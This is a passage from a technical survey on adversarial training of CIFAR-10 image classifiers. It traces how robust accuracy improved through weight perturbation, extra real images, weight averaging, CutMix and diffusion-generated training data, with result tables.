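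On the small network, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73% under 20-step PGD, removing most of the overfitting. Accuracy at the best epoch also rose, from 52.79% to 55.39%. Other remedies that used only CIFAR-10 had improved the best epoch by a fraction of a point at most. The WideResNet results that follow use AutoAttack.

| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain |
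|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART, a loss that stresses misclassified pictures | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.13 |
| Pre-training on other photographs | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.47 |
| Carmon and colleagues, extra real images | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.52 |

The first three rows use CIFAR-10 alone and the same WRN-34-10 architecture as in 2017. TRADES with AWP reached 56.17% robust accuracy, 2.43 points above the best earlier score, and raised clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36%.

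*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. In its experiments, small changes to the weights raised the best robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lowered it, probably because the network spends capacity on resisting them. These findings agree with the small-network results above, where the gain was ten points at the end of training and 2.6 at the best epoch.

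In October 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues) reported robust accuracy of 57.14% for a WRN-70-16 and 56.82% for a WRN-34-20, both trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The same recipe reached 65.87% with extra real images.

### What held the scores back

The stall was hard to see because evaluations were weak. MART led TRADES by 2.2 points in the tests of Wu and colleagues under the 20-step PGD attack that most papers used, but trailed it by two points under AutoAttack. Friendly adversarial training, which weakens the training attack by stopping it early, also looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack. When Pang and colleagues added it to plain adversarial training on a WRN-34-10, clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points, while robust accuracy fell by only 0.2 points under 10-step PGD but by 2.4 under AutoAttack.

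Weak evaluation doesn't explain why true robustness failed to rise, however, because a poor test can't make a good method worse. It may have slowed the search for better methods, because researchers who ranked ideas by PGD would sometimes have kept the wrong one. The new test, AutoAttack, did not end the stall by itself. Croce and Hein published it in March 2020 and AWP followed in April, probably too soon for AutoAttack to have prompted AWP.

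Robust overfitting accounts for a large part of the gap in robust accuracy between the Madry network and TRADES. It was still a limit in 2019, even for methods like TRADES that stopped at a good epoch, because early stopping avoids the damage by cutting training short. According to Wu and colleagues, an early-stopped network correctly classifies only about 60% of its training images under attack, about 20 points fewer than it would after 200 epochs. AWP let training continue without the test score collapsing, and the best score rose.

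Network size is the weakest of the explanations. A network that correctly classifies 84% of its training images under attack has enough capacity to fit them, but it does worse on new ones. Doubling the width added about one point for plain adversarial training and about half a point for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.32 points by moving from a WRN-34-20 to a WRN-70-16. By comparison, AWP gained three points on the smaller WRN-34-10.

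The best-supported explanation for the slow progress is too little training data. In May 2019, Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% robust accuracy by adding real photographs to the training set, using a network smaller than the one TRADES used. That was more than six points above any model trained on CIFAR-10 alone at the time. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, extra images had almost the same effect on a much smaller network.

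The results for AWP fit this explanation too. AWP added 3.09 points to TRADES trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 0.52 to Carmon's network, which also uses the TRADES loss but trains on 500,000 additional pictures. One would expect this if AWP mostly helps networks that have seen too few pictures. The 2.47-point gain for the pre-trained network is also consistent with this, because the last phase of its training uses CIFAR-10 alone.

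The shortage of data and overfitting are then largely the same explanation, since a network overfits more when it has fewer images to train on. Better training raised robust accuracy from 53.08% in January 2019 to 57.14% in October 2020. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone have gained less than one point since.

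## Extra real images, larger networks and weight averaging, 2019 to 2021

Between January 2019 and October 2020, networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone gained four points of robust accuracy, while those also trained on other photographs rose from 54.92% to 65.87%. Half a million extra images produced much of the second group's rise, and larger networks with better training settings produced the rest.

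The case for extra images began with a theoretical argument. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that a training set large enough for high clean accuracy can be far too small for high robust accuracy. A WideResNet they had trained as Madry's group did classified essentially all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it generalized poorly mainly under attack.

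### Why a robust classifier needs more examples

The proof uses an artificial problem with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has $d$ coordinates:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z .$$

Here each coordinate of $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner does not know. The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large and the noise is this strong, a single coordinate gives almost no information about the label, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all of them.

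A linear classifier with weights $w$ answers with the sign of $\sum_j w_jx_j$. An attacker who can move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ pushes every one against the sign of its weight. The classifier withstands this only if

$$y\sum_j w_jx_j>\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j| .$$

The simplest way to learn from one labelled example is to use it as the weights, $w=yx$. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, every $\theta_j$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. The left side of the inequality is then about 10,000 for a typical new input, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right without an attack. But the weights include the noise in that one example, so they average about 4.1 in absolute value. The right side is therefore 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1, slightly more than 10,000, and the attack succeeds on about half of all inputs.

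If the learner averages 25 labelled examples, the noise in the weights falls from 5 to 1 and their average size falls to about 1.2. The attacker can then remove only about 2,900 from a score that is still about 10,000, so the classifier is robust on nearly every input.

With $n$ examples the noise in the weights is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attack becomes harmless once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is small. That requires $n$ to be about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, and that a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning method achieves robust accuracy meaningfully better than guessing.

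The theorem assumes data that form bell curves around two points. Photographs don't, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many more images CIFAR-10 needs. Whether robustness requires more examples also depends on the data. In a second data model, where each coordinate takes only two values, a classifier that first rounds its input needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why adversarial training does so well on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

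Chen, Min and colleagues later proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that in such models extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before it starts to narrow. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) directly studies how the size of the training set affects a robust model's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, extra photographs also raised clean accuracy, from 84.85% to 90.93% in one comparison with the same network and loss.

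### Why the extra images need no labels

Labelled photographs are expensive, but in the spring of 2019 four groups independently noticed that most of the extra examples did not need labels. The TRADES loss already had a term that penalises predictions that change under attack, and computing it requires only the classifier's own predictions. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) built their argument in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* on the same split between accuracy and stability.

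In the Gaussian problem, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples is already accurate on unaltered inputs, so it can predict labels for a large unlabelled set. The learner can then average those examples as if the predicted labels were correct. If a share $p$ of the labels is correct, the average is $(2p-1)\theta$ plus noise. Wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction, and more examples reduce the noise.

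Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this procedure reaches high robust accuracy with the same number of labels that ordinary classification requires. The proof holds if the guessed labels are right at least about 58% of the time ($2p-1 \ge 1/6$). The procedure needs only a constant factor more examples in total than training on fully labelled data. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result for a single labelled example.

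Both proofs assume that the unlabelled examples come from the same source as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples are relevant and the rest are noise, the total number needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, so a set that is half irrelevant has to be four times as large.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the argument into a training method, robust self-training, and looked for images in 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. That collection contains 79,302,017 pictures from image search engines, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Few of them show a CIFAR-10 class, and the search keywords often don't match what a picture shows.

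To find the useful images, Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else. They trained the eleventh output on a million random images whose keywords don't occur in CIFAR-10. The network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the others with 93.8% accuracy. From the collection, they kept the 50,000 images it assigned most confidently to each class, 500,000 in all. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal. They estimated that 90 to 95% of the set was relevant, and left the errors in because other people's unlabelled data would have them too.

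A second WRN-28-10, trained normally on CIFAR-10 alone, then labelled the images. It had 96.0% clean accuracy and didn't need to be robust because it was only given unaltered images.

The final network, also a WRN-28-10, was trained from scratch on both sets with the TRADES loss and $\beta=6$. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new set, which was ten times as large. The 39,000 updates therefore made 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and ten through the new set, and took 28 hours on four GPUs.

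The paper reported 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against its network, with 40 steps and five restarts. Under the same attack, the published TRADES network had 55.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack later lowered the new network's robust accuracy to 59.53%, which still stands, and that of TRADES to 53.08%. The new network's lead shrank only from 7.1 points to about 6.5.

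The published TRADES network was larger, a WRN-34-10, so the comparison understates the gain from the extra images. When Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, it overfitted and ended at 50.8%. With the original TRADES settings and early stopping, it reached 54.1%, which was 8.4 points below the network trained with the extra images. The extra images also stopped the overfitting.

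Adding the same 500,000 images to ordinary training raised clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4% and left robust accuracy at zero. This fits the theory, in which CIFAR-10 is already big enough for ordinary classification.

Carmon and colleagues varied the number, relevance and labels of the extra pictures:

- A random 100,000 of the 500,000 gave about half the gain, so returns were diminishing. With 40,000 the network did worse than the TRADES baseline, probably because the group had not retuned the training settings for so few pictures.
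- Completely random pictures from the collection neither helped nor harmed adversarial training. At 80% relevance the gain was close to the full one.
- With only 8,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, the method still beat fully labelled training without extra images. (The classifier that selected the pictures had used all the labels, though.)

The house-number dataset SVHN has 531,000 extra images with true labels, which allowed a direct test of whether true labels matter. At a budget of 4/255, a network trained on the 73,000 core images had 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels.

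### Two other ways to use outside images

Uesato and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same method and tested two versions of it. One trains the network to give the same answers on attacked images as it currently gives on clean ones. The other labels the unlabelled images with an ordinary classifier, keeps those labels fixed, and applies plain adversarial training. Combining the two worked best. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, the method reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% when trained on the 4,000 alone and 55.5% when trained with every label.

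Their best network used 200,000 pictures from Tiny Images. With 500,000, which they chose with keywords and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, results got worse.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had tried a different approach in January 2019. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, they adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and then on CIFAR-10 for only five epochs at a very low learning rate. Pre-training without attacks, or with attacks aimed at chosen wrong classes, gave little robustness.

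Pre-training on ImageNet didn't depend much on images of the CIFAR-10 classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the test on a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. Even when they trained only the last layer after pre-training, the network reached 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 45.8% that Madry's group had reported for full training.

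| Training images besides CIFAR-10 | Claimed | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 56.61% | 53.08% |
| ImageNet, for pre-training | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| 200,000 from Tiny Images (Uesato's group) | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| 500,000 from Tiny Images (Carmon's group) | 62.5% | 59.53% |

The claim by Uesato and colleagues was the most accurate because they tested with the stronger MultiTargeted attack. The 56.03% on RobustBench is for a WRN-28-10, which may not be the network behind their claim, since they also trained a much deeper one. In mid-2019, ImageNet pre-training had a higher claimed robust accuracy than their method, but its re-measured score is lower.

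Carmon's network is 3.5 points ahead of Uesato's on the leaderboard. Carmon and colleagues declined to say whose loss was better because the two groups also used different batch sizes and selection rules. The number of extra images probably explains part of the lead, since increasing it from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.8 points in a later test by Gowal's group at DeepMind.

### Depth, activations and averaged weights

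Over the next year and a half, robust accuracy with extra data barely rose, and adversarial weight perturbation added half a point. In October 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, from Gowal's group, raised the record by almost six points without introducing a new principle. The group trained more than 150 networks, changed one setting at a time, and combined the changes that helped. The baseline was a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training. Each row below gives the gain from one change, in points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack-type attacks combined with MultiTargeted.

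| Change | CIFAR-10 alone | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Seven extra images for every three from CIFAR-10 | – | +0.95 |
| WRN-46-15 instead of WRN-28-20 | +0.96 | +0.66 |

SiLU is the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which looks like a ReLU with the corner at zero rounded off. Only SiLU helped consistently in these experiments, although some earlier work had suggested that any smooth activation helps adversarial training.

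The last row compares two large networks with about the same number of parameters and training time, so it shows that depth helped more than width at that size. Larger networks also generally did better.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The averaged copy of the weights plays no part in training, but the evaluator tests it instead of the trained weights. With $\tau=0.995$, it is roughly an average over the last 200 steps. The averaged network was more robust than the trained one and stayed near its best robustness for about 25 epochs, so the exact moment to stop training mattered less.

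Adding more images did not always raise robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon's selection with a different classifier and got 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Larger sets include lower-ranked images, fewer of which show a CIFAR-10 class.

The effects were roughly additive. With extra images, the separate gains from changing the loss, activation, averaging and batch mix add up to 3.85 points, and the full recipe improved the WRN-28-10 by 4.35 points, to 62.76%. The WRN-70-16 added another 3.11 points and reached 65.87%. This was 6.34 points above Carmon's network, which is also a WRN-28-10. About half of that improvement came from training details and half from using a network with seven times as many parameters.

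The same WRN-70-16 scored 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so the extra images added 8.73 points. That is more than twice the combined gain from better training methods in 2019 and 2020 for networks trained without extra images.

One WRN-70-16 trained with extra images and the MART loss scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD. That would have been the highest score until August 2023, but the group's stronger attacks reduced it to 60.63%.

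### Why CutMix needs weight averaging

Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup, which alter training images, gave no better robust accuracy than early stopping, and the Gowal paper came to a similar conclusion about such methods. Five months later, some of the same researchers reversed that conclusion in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). They noticed that the earlier tests had measured whether these methods raise the best robust accuracy reached during training. Some of the methods also stop robust accuracy from falling afterwards, and weight averaging can make use of that.

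Averaging weights works somewhat like ensembling the networks from successive training steps, which helps only if those networks are about equally good and make different mistakes. With ordinary random crops, a WRN-28-10 overfits soon after the learning rate drops, so the later networks are worse than the earlier ones. As the earlier networks contribute less to the average, its robust accuracy falls too. With extra real images, the network does not overfit, and averaging helps throughout training.

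CutMix replaces a rectangle of one training image with the same area of another and mixes the two labels in proportion. If part of a dog image covers a quarter of a cat image, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. Without weight averaging, the best robust accuracy under CutMix was about the same as with random crops, but it didn't fall after the peak. With averaging, it kept rising until the end of training. The later conference version, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), adds direct evidence for the voting explanation by showing that the networks at different steps had the same total accuracy but differed on individual images.

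Mixup also prevented overfitting, but its best score was lower, and with weight averaging it gained only 0.91 points over random crops. Cutout with weight averaging did better. AutoAugment and RandAugment, whose policies were tuned for ordinary classifiers, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

| Network | Extra images | Random crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 54.44% | 57.50% |
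| WRN-70-16 | None | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 | 65.88% | 66.56% |

All of these networks use weight averaging. Without extra images, CutMix added about three points at both sizes. To check that the gain wasn't due to chance, the group trained ten WRN-28-10 networks with random crops and ten with CutMix. The standard deviation was 0.39 points for random crops and 0.24 for CutMix.

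The 60.07% is almost two points above 58.09%, the highest score on RobustBench for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The leaderboard doesn't list this network, so the figure comes from the group's own test. But the group's figures for its listed networks are slightly lower than AutoAttack's, so there is little reason to doubt this one. Networks trained without added images probably improved by about three points after October 2020, although their gain on the leaderboard is less than one.

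With extra images the gain was much smaller, and CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by a percentage point. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a small network can't make full use of half a million real images and benefits less from altered images than from real ones.

CutMix raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy to 66.56%, a record from March 2021 until February 2023. This was only 0.69 points above the previous record, and some of that gain could be chance, because the group trained two networks for each setting, reported the one that did better on held-out images, and gave no spread for networks this large. Clean accuracy rose by more, from 90.51% to 92.23%.

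### What the extra images cost in comparability

Scores are hard to compare even among networks trained with extra images, because they depend on which images are chosen from a collection. When Gowal and colleagues selected 500,000 images with their own classifier instead of Carmon's, the same training scored 0.71 points higher, a slightly larger gain than CutMix later added to the record. Networks in the extra-data group used ImageNet, 200,000 Tiny Images or 500,000 Tiny Images, so their order on the leaderboard isn't a ranking of their training methods.

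Test images could also get into training, since CIFAR-10's test set comes from the same collection. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of any test image. This rule is far stricter than removing copies, because two pictures can differ by 36 levels out of 255 in every colour value and still be within the limit. It eliminated 13.5 million candidates, about a sixth of the collection. The group inspected pairs beyond the limit and found them substantially different. Gowal and colleagues also removed duplicates of test images before making their own selections.

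The test set still had a small influence, because Carmon and colleagues decided when to stop training the selection classifier partly by how well it recognized CIFAR-10 test images as CIFAR-10 images. That choice involved no attacks and didn't use the ten class labels, so it can hardly have raised robust accuracy much.

The extra images resemble the test images unusually closely. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 of them and found the image most similar to each, using a measure based on a neural network's features. The closest match was a CIFAR-10 training image for 30.12% of them, a test image for 29.20%, and another extra image for the rest. Of the images made with CutMix, 84.04% were closest to a training image and 4.45% to a test image. Extra images that are as likely to resemble a test image as a training image fill gaps in the training set, which altered copies of training images mostly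 can't do. Few people who want a robust classifier for another task will have extra images from the same source as their test set, so the 8.73 points that these images added are probably close to the most that this many real images can add.

The supply of extra real images was also limited. Carmon and colleagues thought that Tiny Images had few relevant pictures beyond their 500,000, and Gowal's test with a million supports this. In June 2020 the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive labels and pictures, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Rebuffi and colleagues used the 500,000 pictures that Carmon's group had selected and posted online. In the same 2021 paper, they also trained networks on images from generative models, which require no outside collection.

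## Generated training images, 2021 to 2024

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can keep producing new ones as long as computation is available, so the supply doesn't run out as it did with Tiny Images.

In March 2021 a network trained with a million generated images had 64.58% robust accuracy, two points below the best network trained with extra real images. By April 2024 one trained with 300 million had 73.71%.

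### Sampling, labelling and mixing

Most of this work generates images with a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to the training images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until a picture remains. The 2021 papers used an early version from 2020, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM).

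Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe the procedure in three steps. They first train two models on the 50,000 images, a generator and an ordinary classifier. The classifier has 95.68% clean accuracy. They then sample images from the generator and let the classifier label them. Finally, they train the robust network on both sets:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),c(x))\Big].$$

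Here $c(x)$ is the label the ordinary classifier assigns to a generated image, and $\alpha$ is the share of real images in each batch. This is robust self-training with generated images instead of collected photos. In practice the group used the TRADES loss rather than plain cross-entropy.

The standard set has a million images, 100,000 per class. With weaker generators, the group sampled five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the classifier labelled most confidently, as Carmon and colleagues had done with photographs.

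Using a larger set of generated images does not make training longer, because researchers count 50,000 training images as one epoch, whatever their source. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, an epoch consists of 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. With a larger generated set, the network sees each generated image less often.

### Why images from the same 50,000 photographs can help

It isn't obvious that training on generated images should help, because the generator learned only from 50,000 images that the classifier could have used directly. For ordinary classification, researchers widely believed that generated images were worse training data than the originals.

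Gowal and colleagues argue that an added training image is useful if it is realistic but not close to an image already in the set. Most ways of altering training images produce images too close to the originals. The group repeated the nearest-neighbour test of Rebuffi and colleagues on 10,000 mixup images, and the closest match was a training image for 90.34% of them and a test image for 3.91%. For DDPM images the shares were 29.29% and 29.17%, so a generated image was about as likely to be closest to a test image, which the generator was not trained on, as to a training image. The generator adds no new photographs, but its images approximate what lies between the existing ones.

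Even images from a crude model of the data improve robust accuracy slightly. For each class, the group reduced the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each, computed the mean and covariance of these numbers, and drew 100,000 random points from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Converted back into images, the points are coloured blurs. Training a WRN-28-10 on 20% blurs and 80% real images raised its robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is about as large as the one from TRADES or weight averaging, though the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.39 points over ten runs.

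Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which training on generated images alone would make a classifier as robust as training on unlimited real data. Rebuffi and colleagues had already listed these conditions in an appendix in March 2021.

- The classifier that supplies the labels is right on every realistic image.
- The generator does not produce images that are adversarial examples for that classifier.
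- The generator has some chance of producing images from every region of realistic images, however small the chance.

The proof assumes a network with unlimited capacity, which can reduce its loss under attack to zero on everything the generator produces. Since the generator covers every region of realistic images and the labels there are correct, the loss on real images must also be zero. The blurry images do no harm because the network can fit them too.

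A real network has limited capacity, so it cannot be robust on every input, and fitting blurry generated images uses up some of that capacity. The generator must therefore also produce images about as often as they occur in reality, which means a better generator should give a more robust classifier.

The group tested the effect of capacity by treating images from one generator, BigGAN, as real data. They trained networks on a mix of 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than a ResNet-18. A large network can therefore be trained on much poorer data than a small one.

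None of the three conditions holds exactly on CIFAR-10, but the method doesn't need them to. When the labelling classifier had only 74.47% clean accuracy, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, above the best score at the time for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The argument is weaker on the third condition, which the proof assumes without showing that a generator fitted to 50,000 images will reach the regions those images miss. The nearest-neighbour counts are the main evidence that a diffusion model does.

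### FID, the usual measure of image quality

The usual measure of a generator is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An evaluator feeds real and generated images to Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers for each image from one of its last layers. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of these numbers over the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the generated ones,

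$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single number per image, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images have mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower is better, and zero means the two sets have the same means and covariances.

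Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators. The baseline without generated images is 54.44%.

| Generator | FID | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve per class | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 55.99% |
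| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 60.73% |

Ranking the generators by FID mostly matches their ranking by robust accuracy but reverses the top two. StyleGAN2 has a lower (better) FID than DDPM, but the network trained with its images had 2.56 points lower robust accuracy. FID compares only summary statistics, and a generator that had memorized the training set would score almost perfectly while adding nothing to the training data. StyleGAN2's images lie slightly closer to training images than to test images, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as a sign of slight memorization.

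Most BigGAN images are nearest to other BigGAN images, so they are either unrealistic or too much alike. A network trained only on them had 51.61 points higher robust accuracy on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10's test images. A network trained only on DDPM images had a gap of 5.74 points and reached 58.43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about four points more than one trained only on the 50,000 real images.

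### The results of 2021

Rebuffi and colleagues reported the first strong results with generated images in March 2021, in the same paper that set the record with real images. Using a million added DDPM images and CutMix, they reached 64.20% with a WRN-70-16 and 64.58% with a deeper WRN-106-16. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, posted by Sehwag and colleagues a month later, also recommends diffusion models over other generators. It proves that the gap between a classifier's robust accuracy on generated and real images has an upper limit that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Their best network, a ResNeSt-152 trained with 10 million generated images, is listed at 62.79% on RobustBench.

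In October 2021 Gowal and colleagues generated 100 million images and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. The networks in the table are all WRN-70-16s, but their training recipes also differ in smaller ways.

| Added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million DDPM images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million DDPM images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
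| 500,000 real images | 92.23% | 66.56% |

Gowal and colleagues wrote that their robust accuracy of 66.10% beat every RobustBench entry that used outside data. Their comparison stopped at 65.87%, the record from October 2020, and left out the 66.56% that several of them had posted in March 2021 using real images. Training on generated images therefore still gave half a point less robust accuracy than training on real ones, and 3.5 points less clean accuracy, even with two hundred times as many images.

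These networks showed no sign of masked gradients. After AutoAttack's targeted attacks had finished, Square Attack did not fool any of the five CIFAR-10 networks on additional images.

For the next sixteen months, no one improved on 66.10% with generated images. Other groups using one to ten million DDPM images stayed below 64%.

### A better diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the whole recipe of Rebuffi's group but replaced the DDPM generator with EDM, the elucidating diffusion model that Karras and colleagues published in 2022. EDM needs only about 20 steps per image. Its FID on CIFAR-10 without class labels is 1.97, against 3.17 for DDPM, although people can't tell the two models' images apart.

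In one of several tests to isolate the effect of image quality, Wang and colleagues took a single trained diffusion model and changed only the numerical method that removes the noise. FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, and the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the images rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. The gain therefore came from more faithful sampling.

They also varied the number of sampling steps in class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM. A class-conditional model takes the class as an input, so an image generated with the input "frog" can be labeled "frog". An unconditional model takes no class input, so a separate classifier has to label its images.

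| Sampling steps | FID, conditional | Robust accuracy, conditional | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Robust accuracy is highest where FID is lowest, in both versions. Going from 5 to 10 steps adds about five points by avoiding bad images, and the differences after that are small. Wang and colleagues trained the 20-step conditional network five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the drop from 20 to 40 steps could be partly chance.

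Class conditioning adds 0.6 to 0.9 points of robust accuracy, and FID doesn't explain all of the gain. The conditional model at 10 steps has a worse FID than the unconditional model at 20 but still gives a more robust network. Better labels are the likely reason, because a conditional model mostly generates the requested class, while a classifier mislabels some of the unconditional model's images.

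### How many images, and for how long

Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared as they added images from a good generator. For each number of added images, they trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the best and last epochs.

| Generated images | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
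| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy peaked at epoch 91 and then fell by nine points. With half a million generated images, it peaked at epoch 395 and did not drop afterward.

In the table, half a million EDM images gave 62.76%, the same score as the WRN-28-10 that Gowal's group trained in 2020 with half a million real images. The two recipes differ in other ways, so the exact match is a coincidence, but EDM images seem to help about as much as photographs from Tiny Images. DDPM images helped less, since a million of them gave only 60.73%. A diffusion model can also generate more than the roughly half a million real images available.

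Going from one million generated images to 50 million added little more than a point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but part of the reason is that the network is never trained on most of the 50 million. It trains for 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images each, or 14 million in total.

With 20 million generated images and larger batches, longer training raised the same network's robust accuracy at its best epoch from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Its final accuracy was never more than 0.05 points below its best. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

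Other training settings changed once data were plentiful. With a million EDM images, CutMix gave 62.81% robust accuracy, against 63.35% for ordinary crops and flips. None of the five alternatives tested beat crops and flips. Raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ above 5 did not help further.

The WRN-28-10 that scored 67.31% was more robust than the 2021 record network, which has seven times as many parameters and trained with real images. A WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.13 points above the 2021 record and 4.59 above Gowal's 66.10%.

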